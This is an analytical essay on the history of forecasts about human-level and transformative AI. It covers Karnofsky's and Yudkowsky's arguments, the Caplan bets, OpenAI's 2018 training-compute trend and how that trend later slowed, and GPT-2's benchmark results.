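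In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser tested the common argument that researchers have always promised AI too soon, so their current forecasts must be too early. He traced many famous predictions to their original sources and found overoptimism between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that self-improving machines would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. After 1973, however, few experts expected human-level AI within a few decades, and the boom of the early 1980s was about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

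Even during the first AI boom, many researchers were cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

The records of some of the best-known early predictions are also unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made other serious mistakes, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser doubted that Herbert Simon meant human-level AI when he claimed that machines would do any human work within twenty years, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This argument is less convincing. People would keep a comparative advantage in some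 jobs even if machines were better at all of them, so Simon may have meant his claim literally.

### Karnofsky's case for at least 10%

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, used both reviews in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May 2016. Because people could argue endlessly about which changes are comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, he gave a more detailed definition of transformative AI, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

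- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives such a change.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016.
- It could drive such a change directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A system that greatly speeds up science might therefore qualify even if it lacks many human abilities. Karnofsky thought this milestone was mostly easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, so it could also arrive earlier. He argued for at least a 10% chance within 20 years as follows:

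1. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave the harder milestone a 10% chance by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). Both dates fell within the 20 years.
2. Computers might already have as much processing power as a brain, or might reach it within 20 years, so a lack of hardware did not rule out an early date.
3. Nobody knew whether AI needed a huge number of specialised insights or a few general ones. Deep learning had improved vision, speech recognition, translation and game playing, which gave some support to the second possibility. Perhaps one to three more advances as general as deep learning would be enough.
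4. A group of researchers had listed the main unsolved problems in AI. The list was not clearly long, and no problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error.
5. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

Karnofsky gave the last three steps much more weight than the first two. He relied most on the researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all early in their careers and close friends of his. They and three others worked on the list. He did not publish the list with his argument, and he acknowledged that he could not expect to convince readers who had not heard the conversations behind it.

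Karnofsky also gave two reasons not to dismiss the forecast as extraordinary. Past overoptimism justified only a modest discount, as Muehlhauser's study had shown, and changes of this size had happened before. The second reason gives the forecast only limited support, because two such revolutions in 10,000 years work out to a chance of about 0.4% for any 20-year period. He thought each revolution had made the next more likely, but most of his 10% estimate still had to come from evidence about AI.

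His figure was a lower limit that he called only moderately stable, though he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He insisted that this was different from "Pascal's mugging", the argument that people must act because the stakes are enormous and nobody can prove that the probability is zero. He could have arrived at a lower number, for instance if the list of problems had been longer. He gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, because researchers could name several slow steps that it would have to go through. Such meat is still far from competitive.

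His weakest claim is that none of the evidence justified a figure below 10%. The evidence did not clearly justify 10% over 5% either. The choice between them depended on the judgment of a few people who worked on deep learning and were probably more optimistic about it than average.

### Why 10% was enough to justify funding

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause by its importance, how much others neglected it, and whether money could make a difference. Work with only a one in ten chance of mattering must do ten times as much good if it does matter to equal work that is certain to matter. He thought the stakes more than made up for those odds, and few other funders were interested.

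Karnofsky had mainly doubted that money could help. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that safety research on current methods would be wasted. But if it arrived within 20 years, it would be more likely to resemble existing systems, and research on those would be useful. He also thought that philanthropists often need decades to build a research field, so a 20-year timeline made it urgent to start. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined its board.

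He also considered it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away. People who plan for early arrival because preparation would help most in that case can easily sound as if they expect it. Effective altruists who discussed what to do if AI arrived by 2036 were not necessarily predicting that it would.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in response to people who wanted to wait until AGI was closer. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time, apparently because they didn't want to look foolish.

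Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expected signs that AGI was coming, but thought people would be able to explain away every one until somebody had built it, so those waiting for general agreement would start preparing too late.

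He supported this with two stories about inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if people at the front of a field could be so wrong, those with average knowledge of it could not see the breakthrough coming at all. He said a technology feels decades away to them until somebody shows them how to build it.

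He thought AI researchers made this worse by judging how far off AGI was from what their current tools could do. People on Twitter told him that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed about five years earlier. A researcher who has spent months getting a network to work will naturally think AGI is far off, but the next generation will find the same work easy.

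Yudkowsky also doubted that the confident sceptics had any model of future progress. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one hesitantly suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another, also hesitantly, suggested a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions such as what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Programs reached about 90% in mid-2019, less than a year after the two years had run out, so the second panellist was right. The hesitation may have reflected sensible caution about short deadlines, but a two-year forecast that only just held gives little support for confident forecasts about several decades.

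### Objections to the essay

The two historical examples are weaker than they look. Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" comes from a 1908 speech, by which time the story made a good joke at his own expense. Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, so he still gave it a 10% chance. Leo Szilard, who had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, recalled Fermi calling the possibility remote and explaining that he meant 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi's case therefore supports Karnofsky's reasoning better than it supports the claim that experts can't see a breakthrough coming, because Szilard had seen it coming and Fermi had given it a reasonable chance.

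One of Yudkowsky's readers defended the forecasters with a 20-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect 20 more rolls on average, even just before the last one. In the same way, if a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 50 years until the moment it arrives. A forecaster who says "fifty years" every year has then made no mistake. But the chance of arrival within the next 20 years is

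1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%,

so it would be a mistake to treat fifty years as a safe distance. The example weakens Yudkowsky's criticism of forecasters while supporting his advice to start early.

In a 2017 MetaFilter discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that AI has the opposite record, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than he had been alive. The objection is only partly right, because Muehlhauser found that most experts stopped making such predictions after 1973. But Yudkowsky could have chosen examples of technologies that arrived late.

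Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how visible the approach of AGI would be. Yudkowsky gave a significant probability to the public seeing little until a secret project had finished. In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which nobody could miss when the usual rate is about 3%. If Christiano is right, people will get something close to an alarm, but they may have only a few years to react.

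Other critics suggested building an alarm. One reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so researchers could agree beforehand on which advances should change their behaviour. Oren Etzioni, who had polled the AAAI Fellows in 2016, later proposed milestones that would serve as "canaries", like the birds that warned miners of gas. A commenter in the forum thread *New article from Oren Etzioni* replied that such milestones help only if there is enough time between reaching them and AGI, an interval as hard to forecast as AGI itself.

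### The bet with Caplan

In January 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI outside human control would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan thought the danger fanciful. Because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended, Caplan gave him $100 at once and will get back $200, adjusted for inflation, if Yudkowsky loses (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking the Earth on that date, or if a person deliberately uses AI to end the world.

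Caplan thought of the bet mainly as a loan. Doubling money in 13 years takes growth of 5.5% a year above inflation, because 2^(1/13) ≈ 1.055. Suppose instead that both men could borrow and lend at 2%. Caplan's $100 would then have grown to $129 by 2030, and the bet breaks even when

200 × (1 − p) = 129,

where p is the probability that AI ends the world by then. That gives p ≈ 35%. At 5.5% interest, p falls to zero, so nobody can work out what Yudkowsky believed without knowing how much he wanted the money in 2017.

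Yudkowsky warned against reading his bet with Caplan as a forecast. He had lost two large bets in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. He joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world, and said the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of what he believed. He did admit that survival until 2030 was the most he had felt he could reasonably ask of that luck. The bet is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive either, since Caplan would still win if AGI arrived in 2028 and humanity survived until 2030.

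The bet is still open. In 2026 a second pessimist, Greg Colburn, accepted $250 on the same terms (Caplan, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colburn must pay back double in less than four years, which is at least 19% a year above inflation, so he has taken a much stronger position than Yudkowsky did. Caplan has also bet with Karnofsky, who wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044 (*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

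### MIRI's shorter timelines

In March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that neither he nor anyone else knew when AGI would arrive, but that, judging from his own actions, he seemed to be planning for a period of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. This range partly reflected his view that he could do little in less than eight years.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published on 30 April 2017, reported that senior staff on average thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. The staff disagreed among themselves, and they still gave a "medium-to-high probability" to AGI not existing by 2035.

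MIRI listed four reasons. The first three were that AI had become more exciting and better funded, that leading laboratories openly named AGI as their goal, and that the companies involved were more clearly profitable. The fourth was AlphaGo, which suggested that existing methods could outperform people at hard tasks without new conceptual breakthroughs. The first three concern money and talent, which AI researchers' off-the-cuff forecasts may have overlooked. They show that people would try harder to build AGI, but only AlphaGo is direct evidence about how hard it is to build.

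Christiano had made a related argument in November 2016, that researchers might be able to build AGI by extending existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic AGI". The argument was about how AGI could be built rather than when, but early arrival is more plausible if researchers don't need a fundamental discovery first.

The change led MIRI's staff to move towards problems relevant to current machine learning and to pay more attention to relations with OpenAI and DeepMind, since new laboratories would have less time to appear. They also decided to keep some new research private, at least through late 2017, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner. In December 2020 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

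### Taylor's "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticised this kind of secrecy, among other things, in her July 2019 post "The AI Timelines Scam". She described an unnamed organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret on the grounds that publishing them would bring AGI sooner. When she told a colleague, he called it a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation.

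Taylor argued that early dates attract money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulation of the human brain within ten years, and the Human Brain Project, which he founded, was later promised more than a billion euros. No such simulation existed in 2019. Taylor thought that fear worked similarly. In a passage that Milan_Griffes (2019) quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, she described people reasoning that others would soon build AGI carelessly, so they had to build it first and discuss their strategy in private. She thought such claims had little evidence behind them and gave the people making them a reason to ask for more money and less scrutiny.

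Scott Alexander replied that companies probably were too optimistic, but that bad reasons for a belief do not make it false. He added that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, and that some of those Taylor criticised were professors. Taylor answered that non-profits and academics had even stronger incentives than businesses. Alexander thought she was counting the biases on only one side. He compared this to calling a political party a scam because its supporters were biased, without considering the biases of the other party's supporters.

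Forecasters also had incentives to give late dates, such as the fear of looking like a crank, which Shane Legg had described. An argument about incentives can therefore justify trusting forecasters less, but it can't show whether their dates are too early or too late. Taylor's point about secrecy is stronger. Outsiders have no reason to change their forecasts because of evidence they can't examine, and that includes Karnofsky's unpublished list of problems. But the 2017 MIRI statement was a poor example of a scam, since it gave its main reasons openly and treated AGI as quite likely to come after 2035.

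### Unfinished work in 2019, and the view from 2026

By the end of 2019, Open Philanthropy had still not published a model that others could use to get from evidence to a date, but its researcher Ajeya Cotra was working on one. She returned to comparisons with biology, but asked how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative program, not just to run one. One of her estimates started from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and another from the computation all animal brains did during evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, given falling hardware prices and growing budgets. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel were meanwhile arguing about how long budgets could keep growing.

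Cotra published her draft in September 2020, with a 50% date of about 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own 50% date to about 2040.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Muehlhauser | High-level machine intelligence | 70% between about 2025 and 2135 |
| March 2016 | Yudkowsky | AGI | Planning for 2024 to 2056 |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 |
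| April 2017 | MIRI | AGI | Medium-to-high probability of none by 2035 |
| September 2020 | Cotra, draft | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2050 |

Half of Karnofsky's 20 years have passed, which by itself would cut a 10% chance to about 5%. But language models have since extended one general method to writing, programming and mathematics, which fits his suggestion that a few broad advances might be enough. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, in August 2021 he put the chance of AI that could automate scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Open Philanthropy has called its 2016 view "very contentious".

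Yudkowsky expected the heads of major laboratories to keep dismissing the danger until the end, but several of them now give some of the earliest dates for AGI. In May 2023 many leading researchers and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so people can now voice the worry without looking foolish. As he predicted, there is still no agreement about when AGI will arrive. He had also written that sceptics would be convinced only when a machine seemed smart in conversation, at which point it would already be AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader commented on the essay that the chatbot seemed pretty smart to talk to, and asked whether that made it AGI.

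Effective altruists still disagree about how to plan when AGI could arrive across a wide range of dates. In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, a post on their forum, one commenter argued, much as Karnofsky had in 2016, that most people should focus on the possibility of early arrival because their work would have more effect in that case. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, another post, a critic hoped that a financial crash would make the movement re-examine its belief in imminent AGI. A crash would show that investors had paid too much for AI companies, which could happen whether AGI is five years away or fifty. It would affect the date mainly by reducing the money available for larger models.

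## The 2018 finding that training compute was doubling every few months

Shane Legg and Richard Sutton based their dates partly on how quickly computers were becoming faster or cheaper. Neither had measured how much computing power researchers used to train an AI system. Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, whom Holden Karnofsky had consulted for his 2016 forecast, estimated it in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018). They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, while chips took about two years to double in power. Some people took this as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, and others as a reason to expect a slowdown. The growth was already stalling by then, and the largest training run known in 2026 is about 100,000 times smaller than it would be if the trend had continued.

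### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Amodei and Hernandez preferred to count operations directly, when a paper described its network in enough detail. AlexNet does about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one picture, and each step is two operations. Working backwards through the network to correct the weights takes about twice as much work again, which triples the total. AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, so its training took

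1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

For papers that left out such details, they started from the hardware. Alex Krizhevsky's two graphics cards could each do at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second, and they ran for five or six days. If they worked at a third of full speed, the total is

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The chart in the post has 15 systems. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were well known, used a lot of computing power for their time, and came with enough information to estimate how much. Besides AlexNet, they included programs for translation and speech transcription, DeepMind's Atari program, OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2, and AlphaGo Zero. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) gives a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. That is about 1.6 × 10²³ operations,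 over 300,000 times as many as AlexNet used.

Since 300,000 is about 2^18.2, training compute had doubled a little more than 18 times. AlexNet won its contest in September 2012, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero 61 months later, in October 2017:

61 / 18.2 ≈ 3.4 months per doubling.

OpenAI fitted a line through the whole chart and got the same figure. The first version of the post, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months.

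Amodei and Hernandez aimed for compute estimates within a factor of two or three of the true figures, and a threefold error in the ratio of AlphaGo Zero's compute to AlexNet's would only change the doubling time to 3.1 or 3.7 months. The choice of systems matters more. A later copy of the post, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, separately lists important results that needed little computing power. One is the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors, which was introduced in a June 2017 paper. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/21,000 of what AlphaGo Zero took.

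In a 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the chart back to the Perceptron in 1959. Until 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as chips improved. At that pace, a 300,000-fold increase would take 36 years instead of five. The older estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten. Sastry and colleagues noticed that AI's funding booms and busts hardly affected the trend, but they counted only systems that learn, and much of the money in earlier decades had gone into expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.

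### Why the growth might continue

Most of the increase came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, though better chips also contributed. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results on the chart used one to eight graphics processors, and by 2016 large projects used up to a hundred. New training methods and Google's specialised chips then raised the limit again.

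OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. The largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural network computing to run trained models, so they could move some of those chips to training. Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and that people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". They gave no date for such systems and acknowledged that they could not tell from past growth how long the trend would last.

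Greg Brockman made a bolder prediction in mid-2018, when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technologies. He also used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible, as Ilya Sutskever did in his talks that year.

His five-year forecast is one of the few claims from this debate that can be checked. It implied that by mid-2023, 68 months after AlphaGo Zero, training compute would have doubled 20 times, to about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that training GPT-4, the largest public model at the time, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 8,000 times fewer.

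### How long anyone could pay

Carey asked in July 2018 when the largest training run would become too expensive for anybody. He used the original doubling time of 3.5 months, which means a tenfold increase every 0.97 years. The price of an operation was meanwhile falling tenfold every 4 years by the long-run average, or every 12 years at the recent rate. The number of powers of ten by which costs rise each year is therefore between

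1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 and 1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95,

so the cost goes up tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey has 1.1 to 1.4 because of a slip in his formula, which makes his time limits a few months too generous.)

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments before the final run. Hassabis had estimated that the hardware cost up to $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. Carey then compared his $10 million estimate with the most that anyone might spend on a single experiment.

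| Who pays | Most they might spend | Compared with AlphaGo Zero | Trend ends within | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | 2,000 times | 3.5 to 4.5 years | Early 2023 |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as for the Manhattan Project | 20,000 times | 5 to 6 years | Mid-2024 |
| The US government, if new chips cut prices by a further 1,000 times | $200 billion | 20 million times, in computing power at the old prices | About 10 years | 2028 |

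This argument is strong because it hardly depends on the budgets. Even if Carey had set every limit ten times too low, the trend could have lasted only about one more year. He did underestimate how much companies would invest. By 2026, spending on AI data centres and equipment was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

Nobody came near Carey's spending limits on a single training run. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, cost about $490 million by Epoch AI's estimate, a fortieth of what he thought a company could afford. Carey had said that his dates were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner, for instance if AI proved less profitable than expected. He was right that the growth could not continue for long, but his calculation did not explain why it stopped when it did.

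### Garfinkel's case for pessimism

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post he revised in February 2019, that the same data could just as easily make people expect less from AI. If training compute had grown faster than they thought, each increase had achieved less than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain.

Suppose a test score rose 18 points in the five years to 2017, entirely because of extra computing power. Someone who believed that training compute doubled every two years would attribute about 7 points to each of the two and a half doublings. After learning that there were 18 doublings, they would attribute only one point to each. If growth then returned to one doubling every two years, the score would rise by half a point a year, compared with 3.6 points before.

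Garfinkel pointed out that people usually reason this way about other fields. When drug companies spend more each year to develop about the same number of medicines, observers worry about the future of drug research. He wanted a reason for treating AI differently.

Garfinkel considered one possible reason, that human-level AI might require a minimum amount of computing power and arrive soon after researchers had it. Faster growth would let them reach that minimum sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But this argument requires good evidence about both the minimum and what happens after researchers reach it, and he doubted that anyone could provide both. He also noted that the chart covered only the richest projects. If progress depends more on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher, the trend has little bearing on it.

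His reasoning was sound, but the disappointment he thought likely did not follow. Growth slowed, yet AI became much more capable, partly because developers used their computing power for something more useful. GPT-3 took less than twice as many operations to train as AlphaGo Zero, but it could do a wide range of language tasks, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Better methods also contributed. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale, which leaves about a third for everything else. The average return on computing power in image recognition and board games was a poor guide to the return on text.

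### "The Bitter Lesson"

A month after Garfinkel's revision, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gave a historical reason to expect continued returns on computing power. It expanded his 2015 argument that general methods with more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge in fields such as chess, Go and vision.

One of Sutton's examples was speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in which some teams built human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract into their systems. The winning teams used statistical models with less of this knowledge and much more computation. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but later stops helping and even hinders progress, and that a system based on search or learning then overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

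Sutton thought researchers kept making the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs because their projects were short. Computing power changes little during one project, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it perform better.

The essay is often cited together with the OpenAI chart, but the two rest on different trends. Sutton relied on the decades-long fall in the price of computation, not on budgets that grew tenfold a year, so his lesson could still hold after the 3.4-month trend ended. The essay also doesn't help forecast dates, because he wrote only that breakthroughs arrive "eventually", and by his own account Go took 20 years longer than chess.

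Rodney Brooks objected within a week in *A Better Lesson*, which connected Sutton's essay with a fashion among newcomers to the field for putting massive computing power into learning networks rather than designing specialised structures. Sutton's own account of vision leaves some room for design, since he acknowledged that the best image networks use convolution. People designed these networks to look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture. The transformer fits both views. Researchers invented it in an experiment that used little computing power, and companies then trained transformers with tens of millions of times as much.

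### The trend after AlphaGo Zero

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled about 28.2 times in the eight years after AlphaGo Zero:

1.6 × 10²³ × 2^28.2 ≈ 5 × 10³¹ operations by October 2025.

The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of the size the trend predicted would have cost about $49 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Many laboratories no longer publish the details needed to count operations, so Epoch AI infers some figures from test scores, with a typical error of about a factor of two. A larger secret run is possible, but it would have to be 100,000 times larger than Grok 4's to match the trend.

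How fast training compute seems to grow depends heavily on which two systems one compares. The comparisons below use the OpenAI and Epoch AI estimates already given, and 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3.

| From | To | Months | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 61 | 300,000 times | 3.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 31 | 2 times | About 3 years |
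| GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 62 | 1,700 times | 5.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 93 | 3,100 times | 8 months |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 154 | 1 billion times | 5.2 months |

The OpenAI chart ended at an unusually high point, AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had used most of that system's computing power to generate games for it to learn from, and for years few other projects came close to that scale. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Master, were enough on their own to make growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. After 2018, training compute for the largest models grew by a factor of 3.3 a year with both included and 4.2 without them.

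Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, made a more thorough count, covering 123 systems. They found that training compute for ordinary systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Compute for a separate group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, doubled about every ten months. They admitted that the division between the two groups was partly a judgment call. When they restricted their larger sample to the years that OpenAI had covered, the doubling time was 3.7 months. Amodei and Hernandez had therefore measured that period well, but five years was too short to extrapolate from.

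One plausible explanation, which Epoch AI suggests but is not confident in, is that researchers before 2018 were catching up with the hardware companies already owned. Their early experiments used very little of it, so once deep learning proved useful they could expand from two graphics cards to hundreds of processors without waiting for more to be built. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to fund and build.

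Growth since then has been slower but steadier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 2018 trend was about 11.5-fold a year. Over eight years, that difference compounds to a factor of almost 800, and the pause after AlphaGo Zero accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

Carey's argument applies to the slower trend too. Training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a run that cost $490 million in 2025 would be followed by one costing $20 billion in 2028. Developers have also been training for longer, which contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and that developers may reach this limit around 2027. They could then use more chips, and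 Epoch AI still expects the overall trend to continue through 2030.

### From computing power to a date

The vertical axis of the OpenAI chart shows operations, not ability. Using the chart to forecast human-level AI requires knowing how many operations human-level AI needs and whether a suitable training method will exist by the time that many are affordable. Carey offered several guesses at the number of operations needed.

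His main one was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for the first eighteen years of life. He argued that an AI trained with that much computation should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can, if it had similar data, similar built-in knowledge and an equally efficient way of learning. The median published estimate for simulating a brain was 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eighteen years at that rate is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which the trend would have reached by early 2022.

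Grok 4's training used nearly that much compute in 2025. Grok 4 could answer many questions that few adults can, but it did not have all the abilities of an eighteen-year-old. It was not much better than smaller models of the same period, such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Either the estimate for the brain is too low or the training method was less efficient than a child's learning, but Carey's calculation doesn't show which.

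He also allowed for machines learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero had needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which at an hour per game is 285 years of play. Simulating a brain for that long would take 16 times as many operations, or 14 more months of the trend. Simulating the evolution of all nervous systems, an approach that Ajeya Cotra later included in her estimate, would remain out of reach for decades. Carey guessed that AGI would need less computation than that, but he could not say whether it would come before or after the 285-year mark.

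The estimates for the brain itself ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. By the lowest, AlphaGo Zero had already used enough for a human childhood. It takes about 38 doublings to get from the lowest figure to the highest, and the time this takes depends on the trend:

| Doubling time | Time from the lowest estimate to the highest |
|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11 years |
| 5.2 months | 17 years |
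| 2 years | 77 years |

If computing power was the main obstacle, the growth reported in 2018 meant that researchers would pass many of the plausible compute requirements for human-level AI within a decade or so, and a forecaster should have moved some probability from the late twenty-first century to the 2020s and 2030s. If the requirement was more than anyone could pay for, or if the main obstacle was a missing idea, the finding changed little. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws that linked training compute to how accurately a network predicts text, but not to which human jobs it could do.

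## GPT-2 in 2019 and expectations just before GPT-3

The scaling laws of January 2020 describe networks that predict text. OpenAI's GPT-2 had brought such networks into the debate about human-level AI only a year earlier. Some people saw GPT-2 as a step towards general language ability, while others saw a familiar method with more data. The best-known commentators gave no dates for human-level AI, but their dispute matters for timelines because it was partly about whether larger networks of the same kind would keep gaining abilities.

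### Learning other tasks by predicting text

GPT-2 takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(passage) = p(1st token) × p(2nd, given the 1st) × p(3rd, given the first two) × …

During training, the program adjusts the network's weights to make real text more probable. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and could take up to 1,024 earlier tokens into account.

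For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted varied text of decent quality, so they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points from other users. After removing duplicates and Wikipedia, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

Radford and colleagues suspected that a large enough network would learn other tasks because doing so would help it predict text. Web pages contain many incidental examples of these tasks, such as a French remark followed by "which translates as" and an English version. A network that can translate will predict the English words more accurately. They tested this idea zero-shot, meaning that they gave GPT-2 tasks without training it on examples of them. For translation and factual questions, they put a few examples in the prompt but left the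 weights unchanged.

| Test | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text in eight standard collections | Best published result on seven | About half as good as the record on the eighth |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | Previous record 59.2%, people over 95% |
| Missing common noun in a children's book | 93.3% | Previous record 85.7%, people 96% |
| Winograd schemas | 70.7% | Previous record 63.7%, people over 92% |
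| Questions about a document, in conversation | 55 points | People 89, best trained system close to that |
| Summarizing news articles | 21.4 points | Three random sentences 21.0, best system 32.8 |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 points | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Translating English into French | 5 points | Slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary |
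| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that could look up documents |

GPT-2 did best on tests closest to its training. On one of these, LAMBADA, it first got 52.7% right, because it often chose a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. It beat the old record only after Radford and colleagues filtered out common words that rarely end sentences.

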